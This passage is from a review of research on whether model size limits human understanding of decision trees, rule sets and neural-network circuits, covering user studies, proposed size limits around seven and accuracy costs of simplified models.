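| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 88% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96% |
| Find an unusual property of some members of a class | 73% |

People's speed depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. In the classification task, people were significantly slower when the answer was in a deeper leaf in 13 of 18 comparisons between otherwise similar questions. More leaves also slowed them down, but hardly mattered when the question was trivial because the answer was near the top. Neither depth nor the number of leaves clearly affected how many questions people answered correctly.

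The participants then rated whole trees. More than 90% found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. Across the 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. Lage and colleagues had asked whether the number of nodes or the length of paths matters more. For small trees, path length seems to matter more when people work through one case, and the number of leaves when they judge the whole tree.

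Factors other than size also affected comprehension. On a scale where 3 meant "much more comprehensible", the advantage of trees with 4 leaves over trees with 10 averaged 1.92, and the advantage of meaningful names over meaningless ones averaged 1.54. Negating a statement that people had to check increased the difficulty of the question more than adding leaves or depth did.

### A study with opposite results for two subjects

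Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-oriented assessment of classification model understandability*, showed students pairs of models and asked which they understood better. Three tree-learning and three rule-learning programs produced the models from two datasets, one about labour contracts and one about prescribing contact lenses. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, students found larger models easier to understand for labour contracts, but smaller ones easier for contact lenses.

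Allahyari and Lavesson thought prior knowledge explained the difference. Students knew something about work contracts, so the extra steps and attributes may have helped them see how the model reached its decision. They probably knew much less about fitting contact lenses, so extra detail gave them more to work out.

Later researchers have described this study in different ways. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are less understandable, without mentioning the opposite result. They give the sample as 50 students, while Fürnkranz and colleagues give it as 100. *On the Understandability of Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2017) quotes Allahyari and Lavesson's own conclusion that size and understandability are negatively correlated "at least in some cases".

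The result for labour contracts is weak evidence that size itself helped. The models came from different programs, so the larger ones may also have differed in form or in which attributes they used. If each program produced one model per subject, the correlation for each subject came from only six models. The students only compared the models, so we don't know whether they could have used the larger ones correctly.

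Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by the computer scientist Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision-tree program's rules as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes model, which gives every attribute a weight. These explanations listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis separately.

### Being able to apply a rule and finding it plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that studies like these measure different things. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, which is close to forward simulation. They call it more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. For example, the rule "the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

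Fürnkranz and colleagues give an example from a well-known mushroom dataset. One program learned that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, a rule that covers 2,160 of the mushrooms without mistakes. Another program learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. This rule also makes no mistakes and covers 2,192 mushrooms, only 32 more, but applying it may take five checks instead of one. The researchers nevertheless find the longer rules more convincing, because the shorter ones often depend on a single feature.

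To find out whether other people agreed, the researchers paid people online to judge which rule in each of 158 pairs seemed more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered about the same number of cases. The researchers chose topics that participants would understand without being able to tell whether a rule was true. The table shows the correlation between rule length and preference, where 0 means no relationship and a positive number means that people tended to prefer longer rules.

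| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. People therefore showed no consistent preference for short or long rules. The mushroom result is also less certain than its 250 judgments suggest, because they covered only ten pairs and the analysis treated each judgment as independent. A few unusual rules could have produced much of the correlation.

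### Why a longer rule may seem more convincing

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a woman called Linda. Linda is outspoken and, as a student, cared deeply about social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. 85% of people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The longer description sounds more like Linda, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

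However, preferring a longer rule is not always a fallacy, because an extra condition can make the rule's prediction more reliable. A mushroom with two warning signs may well be more likely to be poisonous than a mushroom with one. The extra detail in the Linda problem is instead part of the claim itself, so it can only make the claim less probable.

People may also misread "and" in a rule. "He invited friends and colleagues" normally means he invited both groups, not only the people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer or the same number.

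Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by giving new participants extra screening questions, which they could answer correctly only if they noticed that a rule's conditions could never all be true together. Among those who passed, the correlation between length and preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the failure rate also rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants may have been more careful in general, so the change might not come only from understanding "and".

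A single relevant condition can also make a rule more attractive. Other participants rated how strongly each condition in the city rules pointed to a good or bad quality of life. People tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (correlation 0.31). For mushrooms, preference correlated positively with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature, but slightly negatively with the average relevance of its features. A long rule has more chances to include one condition that impresses the reader, even if the others add little.

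Longer rules may gain a further advantage when people see statistics about them. One rule in the film experiment predicted that English-language films would be rated as bad, and it was right about 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 out of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, that one-point difference means very little. But participants who saw such figures favoured rules with higher percentages, and the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences. Adding conditions often raises the percentage while reducing the number of cases, so this tendency would favour longer rules.

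Fürnkranz and colleagues also suspected that people prefer rules with conditions they recognise. They used the links to each condition's Wikipedia article to estimate how familiar the condition was, but found no significant relationship between familiarity and preference.

### Solutions to the same problem

People may find one of two equally good answers to the same problem easier to understand. *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with packing problems, in which a computer has to fit as much as possible into several bins. People don't have to simulate a rule in this task, but it shows what can affect their judgments when the size of the problem stays the same.

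Suppose there are two bins, with room for 9 and 6, and four items of sizes 6, 4, 3 and 2. One solution puts 6 and 3 in the large bin and 4 and 2 in the small one. Another puts 4, 3 and 2 in the large bin and 6 in the small one. Both pack everything. Someone would get the first solution by starting with the large bin and repeatedly adding the largest item that fits, which computer scientists call a greedy method.

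The main study recruited 87 people online and kept 73. They practised on seven problems, then saw pairs of equally good solutions with 4 to 6 bins and 7 to 9 items and chose the one that was easier to understand. Three features predicted their choices:

- **Visual order:** whether the display listed the bins and items by size.
- **Similarity to the greedy solution:** how few assignments someone would have to add or remove to reach it. In the example above, the second solution has three items in different bins, so the difference is six.
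- **Simple bins:** a score that combined the number of items in each bin, their relative sizes and the empty space.

When two solutions were equal on all three measures, people chose the one on the right about 45% of the time. Making the right-hand solution less orderly by one standard deviation, a typical difference between the pairs, lowered that share by 8.8 percentage points. An equal drop in similarity to the greedy solution lowered it by 7.6 points, and in simplicity of the bins by 5.7. The score for simple bins combines three things, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

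These features explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. Pegler and colleagues thought people also had other systematic reasons for their choices, because 64 of the 73 gave consistent answers to three linked comparisons. But three random choices would be consistent 75% of the time, so this is a fairly weak test.

The participants may also have preferred tidy-looking solutions without understanding them better. They chose slightly faster when the solutions differed more in their similarity to the greedy solution, but the other two features had no significant effect on speed. Pegler and colleagues suggest asking people to find errors in solutions or complete unfinished ones, which would measure understanding more directly.

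### Whether the results really conflict

*User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) distinguishes between measures of errors, time and opinions. Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate these measures.

| Study | Errors | Time | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huysmans and colleagues | More with larger models | Longer with larger models | Less confidence with larger models |
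| Piltaver and colleagues | No clear effect | Longer with deeper questions and often with more leaves | Smaller trees more comprehensible |
| Allahyari and Lavesson | Not measured | Not measured | Larger models more understandable for one subject, smaller for the other |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Longer rules more plausible for two subjects, no difference for two |

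All the evidence in favour of larger models comes from people's opinions. It is compatible with Lage and colleagues' finding that participants needed extra seconds for longer decision sets, because a rule can take longer to apply and still seem like a better explanation.

People don't always favour larger models, though, and the wording of the question probably matters. Piltaver and colleagues' rating scale described comprehensible trees as ones that people could use after one reading, remember and explain to someone else. Their participants had also just spent a long time using such trees. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule seemed reasonable or likely to be true, and their participants didn't have to apply the rules.

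The labour-contract result is harder to explain this way, because those students were judging how understandable the models were. Familiarity with the subject isn't enough to explain it either, because Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject and nearly everyone still preferred the smaller tree. The extra attributes in the labour models may have been especially informative, or the students may have preferred something else about those models.

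Extra conditions in a rule can improve its prediction or tell the reader more about the cases it covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the second benefit with elephants. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a much better idea of what elephants are like. Checking every feature on that list would take more work, though, and lead to the same answer.

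In Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiment, the long and short rules covered similar numbers of cases and mostly had similar accuracy, so better predictions can't explain a preference for the long ones. The apartment-price experiment added six features without changing the rounded prices, and people became worse at predicting the model's output. None of these studies compared informative and uninformative additions of the same length. Researchers could do so by giving people a short rule and two longer versions, one with conditions that help explain the prediction and one with conditions that don't. If the same people applied and rated all three, the results would show whether useful information makes up for the extra work or only makes the rule more appealing.

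## Arguments from human limits to a maximum model size

Several machine-learning researchers have used findings about memory and rule learning to suggest how large an interpretable model can be. Many of the limits they suggest are close to seven, but the researchers are counting different things.

### Proposed limits

In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) suggested exploring models that make simple use of at most seven pieces of information, a number taken from John Lisman and Marco Idiart's work on short-term memory. Citing Feldman, they suggested models with low Boolean complexity as an alternative, but gave no maximum number of literals. They also thought that experts could take in more detail. *TIP* (2018), a longer version of the paper, described a linear model with 32 groups of diagnoses as simple for experts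 to interpret. That is more than four times the original seven, so the allowance for expertise affects the limit more than the starting number does.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once, and that sparsity is therefore often a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, though not in some domains. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age and past crimes. It predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors.

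Rudin also preferred small models for a reason unrelated to memory, which is that people are more likely to make a mistake when they have more entries to type. If people mistype 1% of the entries on a form, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, credited Feldman with finding that people can understand rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on their ability. Feldman actually found that accuracy fell gradually as complexity rose, with no such cut-off. The range matches Miller's seven plus or minus two, so the two results may have been confused. Nemecek and colleagues cited the range to justify shallow trees, with at most four questions on a path. They also gave two better reasons, which were to fit the tree on an A4 page and to keep enough data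 in each leaf.

Other suggested size limits come from experience with visual displays. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), lists of more than about ten rules can be "surprisingly daunting to interpret". *Graphionale* (2026) tested diagrams of a language model's stated reasons, and one participant asked for three to four layers of three to five boxes each, or 9 to 20 boxes in all.

*Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) starts from the same memory limit of four to seven items but reaches a different conclusion. It describes experts as people who store a very large number of tiny rules in long-term memory, each of which responds to a few items in short-term memory. On this view, a model should consist of many small rules. The limit applies to each rule, so the model as a whole could be enormous.

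Lipton did not propose a numerical limit on model size, but thought that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than compact neural networks. No experiment in the earlier sections tests this. Slack and colleagues' participants did much better with trees than with networks, but all the trees in the study were small.

### Circuits from neural networks

Some researchers look for a small part of a neural network, called a circuit, that performs one task. A person might be able to follow a circuit even if the whole network is far too large to follow.

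Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this easier in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small language models in which most weights are zero. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The remaining circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another indicates which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. A second circuit, which tracks whether a list is inside another list, has 7 nodes and 4 connections.

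These numbers are close to the proposed limits, but Gao and colleagues did not propose a limit themselves. They called circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took a researcher about a day. They expect that explaining complex behaviour in more capable models this way would produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated help to understand.

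They did have good evidence that they understood the list circuit. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. Both the circuit and the full model made this error.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that a model gave to its next word. But for some prompts, the model still gave the word much of its original probability after the researchers disabled those neurons. Other parts of the network could evidently support the same prediction, so a reader who knew only about those neurons would wrongly expect the model to fail without them.

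What counts as small also varies widely. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies a network that generates images, describes graphs with medians of 310 and 493 nodes as having a "small interpretable size". Those medians are about 44 and 70 times a limit of seven nodes.

### The argument from reading speed

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, based their argument on how fast people read. The code and weights of a published language model completely determine its behaviour, so in one sense they explain it perfectly, but nobody could read them all.

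People read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters per word. At seven bits per character, someone who read day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at four bits each, has 28 billion bits and would take seven years to read. Memorising it is even less realistic, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

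This is convincing for large language models, though the standard is very generous. Under it, a model with a billion four-bit weights would count as something a person could read in a year. Doing the calculations would take far longer than reading the weights. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which would take a person more than 220 years at one multiplication per second.

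Reading speed does not help in choosing between a model with ten rules and one with a thousand, because even a thousand rules of ten words each take only 42 minutes to read.

Perhaps someone could replace the weights with a much shorter explanation. Suzuki and Wang proved a limit on this too. Leaving out some small terms, it says that on average

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output.

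Surprise is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a computer could recover all the model's probabilities from it. If the task is complex and the model does it well, the explanation must be long.

A long explanation might still be easy to understand if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang replied that any such explanation has a short version, such as "repeat 01 a million times", and that their result rules out short versions too.

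The result is less informative about tasks with unpredictable outputs. The shortest program for a particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips usually has about 1,000 bits. But a perfect model of the coin also has a surprise of 1,000 bits, and "every sequence is equally likely" explains the model completely. Suzuki and Wang considered this kind of case and pointed out that surprise and complexity are not always so close. They also said that the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to calculate, so the inequality can't give a maximum size. They recommend explaining the parts of a large model's behavior that matter for its use instead of trying to explain everything it does.

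### One model counted in several ways

The museum rule, "if a then b, otherwise c", has 3 features and 4 literals. As a tree, it has 7 nodes and 2 questions on each path, and by Slack and colleagues' formula it takes 8 operations. The rule would meet a limit of seven on features, literals, nodes or questions per path, but would exceed a limit of seven on operations.

The counts diverge quickly as models grow. Suppose every path in a tree has the same number of questions, and every question in the tree is about a different yes/no feature. The literal counts in this table are for a formula written directly from the tree.

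| Questions per path | Features | Nodes | Literals | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 15 | 31 | 22 | 14 |
| 7 | 127 | 255 | 190 | 23 |

A limit of seven nodes or seven literals allows a tree with only two questions per path, and a limit of seven features allows three. A limit of seven questions per path allows a tree with 127 features.

Most trees use some features more than once, which changes the comparison again. If every question at the same level is about the same feature, a tree with seven features can have seven questions on each path and 255 nodes, so a limit of seven features would permit a tree that takes up several pages.

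Someone who proposes a limit of seven therefore has to say what is being counted, and the psychological experiments don't settle this. Miller's participants remembered unrelated items in a list, and none of these counts is clearly equivalent to that. The choice should depend on whether the reader has to follow one case through the tree or read the whole tree.

### Rules on paper

The argument for a maximum size assumes that a person must hold a model in mind to simulate it. Writing the rules down removes most of that need. In a study by Lage and colleagues, participants used ten-line decision sets without a significant loss of accuracy.

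A defender of the limit can reply that when a rule is written down, the reader doesn't have to remember its parts but still has to work out how they relate. Halford and colleagues' participants could see the graph the whole time and still did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The reply is good when the reader has to grasp an interaction all at once, but weaker for simulation, because a tree or a worksheet splits the work into small steps.

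Slips are a more serious problem. Suppose a reader makes a mistake in 1% of steps and any mistake spoils the answer. To get 90% of answers right, the reader can take at most ten steps, or 105 if the mistake rate is only 0.1%. Real readers could manage somewhat more, since some mistakes don't change the output. This does give a maximum size, but it depends on how careful the reader is and how many errors are acceptable, not on working memory capacity.

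### Chunks and the readers who know them

Chunking makes it hard to say how large a model is. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of parity, which here is true when an odd number of five yes-or-no features are yes. Without intermediate concepts, it takes 16 rules with five conditions each, or 80 conditions in total. With named intermediate concepts, it takes eight rules with two conditions each, or 16 in total. The first two rules define "an odd number of the first two features are yes", and each later pair adds one more feature. A limit of ten rules would reject the first version and accept the second, although both always give the same output.

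New names slowed down the participants in Lage and colleagues' study. For parity, though, the names remove four-fifths of the conditions, a much larger reduction than in that study, so the result might be different. None of the experiments above tested a reduction that large on people who could see the rules.

Grouping can also make a graph smaller without making it a better explanation, because it can hide what the reader needs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that uses language models to sort the parts of a circuit into labelled groups, or "supernodes". Its labels were useful for many circuits, but for arithmetic they were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew was there.

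A fair count of a model's size should include every definition that its readers don't already know. The 32 groups of diagnoses, for example, stand in for about 15,000 diagnosis codes in the original data. An expert who already knows which group a patient belongs to has 32 weights to consider. Someone who starts from the codes must first sort them into groups, which may be much more work than adding up the weights.

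### Following one part of a model

A reader who follows one case through the largest tree in the table answers 7 questions and ignores the other 120. This is a strong objection to limiting total size, at least for forward simulation.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, replied that even the explanation of a single prediction can be too long, and cited Miller for the limit. They proposed leaving out features that make little difference. In their example, a path tests three features, but two of them are enough to guarantee the output. If only one of those two is kept, the output stays the same for 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the other features, so an explanation with that feature alone is about 94% reliable.

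The shorter explanation is easier to read but harder to check. To confirm that two features are enough, a reader has to examine the other paths in the tree or trust the program that did so.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, also accept that people can reason about only a few concepts at once. But they design equations whose parts people can understand separately and then combine, so they don't conclude that the whole model must be small. They argue that a limit on total size would rule out equations with more than a fairly small number of variables. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) similarly argues that, with certain caveats, trees and models that add up a separate contribution from each feature can stay interpretable however complex they are.

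A large model can still be interpretable in parts. If a model adds up contributions from 200 features, a reader can look up what age contributes without thinking about the other 199. This is closer to what Lipton called decomposability than to simulatability, because the reader still has to add 200 numbers to work out the output. Some questions also concern the whole model. To find out whether a decision tree ever refuses a loan because of a person's postcode, a reader may have to examine every path that uses it.

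### Limits taken from learning experiments

Nemecek and colleagues cite Feldman to support trees that readers can see on a page, but Feldman's participants had to find the rules themselves and apply them from memory. The evidence suits Dhurandhar and colleagues somewhat better, because they wanted models that people could readily learn, but learning a written model still doesn't require discovering it first. The "cognitive window" in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* avoids this confusion by treating finding rules and applying them as separate tasks.

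Learning experiments might still help a designer choose which of two rules is easier to apply, since Shepard and colleagues' six types rank in the same order by learning errors and by the number of features to check. But the types differ much less in checks than in errors, so a maximum number of literals based on these experiments would probably be far too strict for people who have the rule in front of them.

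### Readers who don't need to simulate the model

Dhurandhar and colleagues define interpretability without requiring simulation. They call a method δ-interpretable for a person or a simpler model if the information it provides reduces that person's or model's error to at most δ times what it was before. A smaller δ means a greater improvement.

In one example, an engineer at a semiconductor factory used a list of at most four rules to find and fix a problem with some gas flows, and the share of wafers that met the specification rose from 80% to 81%. The share of failures fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 0.95. The engineer never had to predict the list's output for a particular wafer. The example doesn't show that four rules was the right number, because the list wasn't compared with a longer one.

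Inspection can be enough for other purposes too. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were public, a judge could quickly find out by searching the list of inputs, even with 130 of them.

Some people need to carry out the model themselves. A nurse may have to calculate a risk score without a computer, and a defence lawyer may want to check one. For them a size limit makes sense, and it should depend on how much time they have and how many errors they can tolerate. But being able to simulate a model doesn't ensure that people will notice its mistakes. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants could predict a two-feature model's output fairly well but still missed its mistakes about apartments with too many bathrooms.

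A small model may even encourage people to think less carefully. Lage and colleagues suggested, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work, that larger explanations might push people to think more carefully, but they did not test this directly.

### What a smaller model costs

A strict limit on model size would do little harm if small models were always as accurate as large ones. Rudin argues that they often are when the data have meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

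The choice of features can matter more than their number. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe Hsien-Yen Chang and Jonathan Weiner's study of health-care costs in Taiwan. A model with 264 diagnosis features had an average error equal to 96.5% of average spending, while a model with 32 broader groups had an error of 103.6%. Adding 19 well-chosen features to those 32 reduced the error to 95.8%, slightly lower than that of the model with 264.

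Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured the cost of simplification step by step on four sets of financial data. They started with an equation that multiplies all the features together, each raised to its own power. They then made four simpler versions:

- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest powers.
- The directional rule keeps the same features but gives them all equal strength, so that only the direction of each effect remains.
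- The scorecard turns each feature into a yes/no condition, such as "income is high", worth one to five points.
- The tally counts how many of those conditions are true.

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the real defaults or frauds above the other cases. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of defaults or frauds in the data. They measured fidelity by comparing how two models rank pairs of cases, rather than by the share of matching outputs. Fidelity is 1 if the models rank every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table gives accuracy first, with fidelity to the full equation in brackets.

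| Data | Random | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

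Removing features hardly changed accuracy. For loans, the researchers went from 42 features to seven in the version they showed to people. But seven was not special, because the number they kept depended on the task. They kept the fewest features that stayed within 0.01 of the full equation's accuracy on separate data, which was about 12 for credit default and 3 for card fraud. A limit of seven would have been looser than necessary for card fraud and might have reduced accuracy for credit default.

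Turning measurements into yes/no conditions reduced accuracy much more. On loans, the scorecard's accuracy was 0.329, compared with 0.885 for the pruned equation with the same features. Part of this loss comes from the researchers splitting almost every feature at its median without looking for better cut-offs, so a model designed as a scorecard from the start might do considerably better.

This matters for simulation because the scorecard and the tally are the versions that a person could most easily run by hand. The loan tally predicts default when at least six of seven conditions are true, and anyone with the cut-offs can count to six. The directional rule, "Predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", and so on, is just as easy to understand, but a reader can't work out the output from it because the wording leaves out how high or low the values must be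 and what to do when only some of the conditions hold. The actual classifier multiplies and divides the seven values and compares the result with a threshold.

The researchers also showed the loan and account-fraud versions to 36 people, mostly AI researchers and finance professionals. Participants rated all three simpler rules as easier to understand than the pruned equation. For every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Finance professionals most often preferred the directional rule (57% of choices), while AI researchers preferred the scorecard or tally (72%). Nobody had to calculate an output, so these results are about readability and preference.

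A simpler rule can also be as accurate as the original without explaining it faithfully. On credit default, the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation, but its fidelity was only 0.74. Ignoring ties, the two ranked about 13% of customer pairs in opposite orders. A bank that replaced the equation with the rule would lose no accuracy by this measure. If it kept the equation but explained its decisions with the rule, some customers would get reasons that didn't match the decision.
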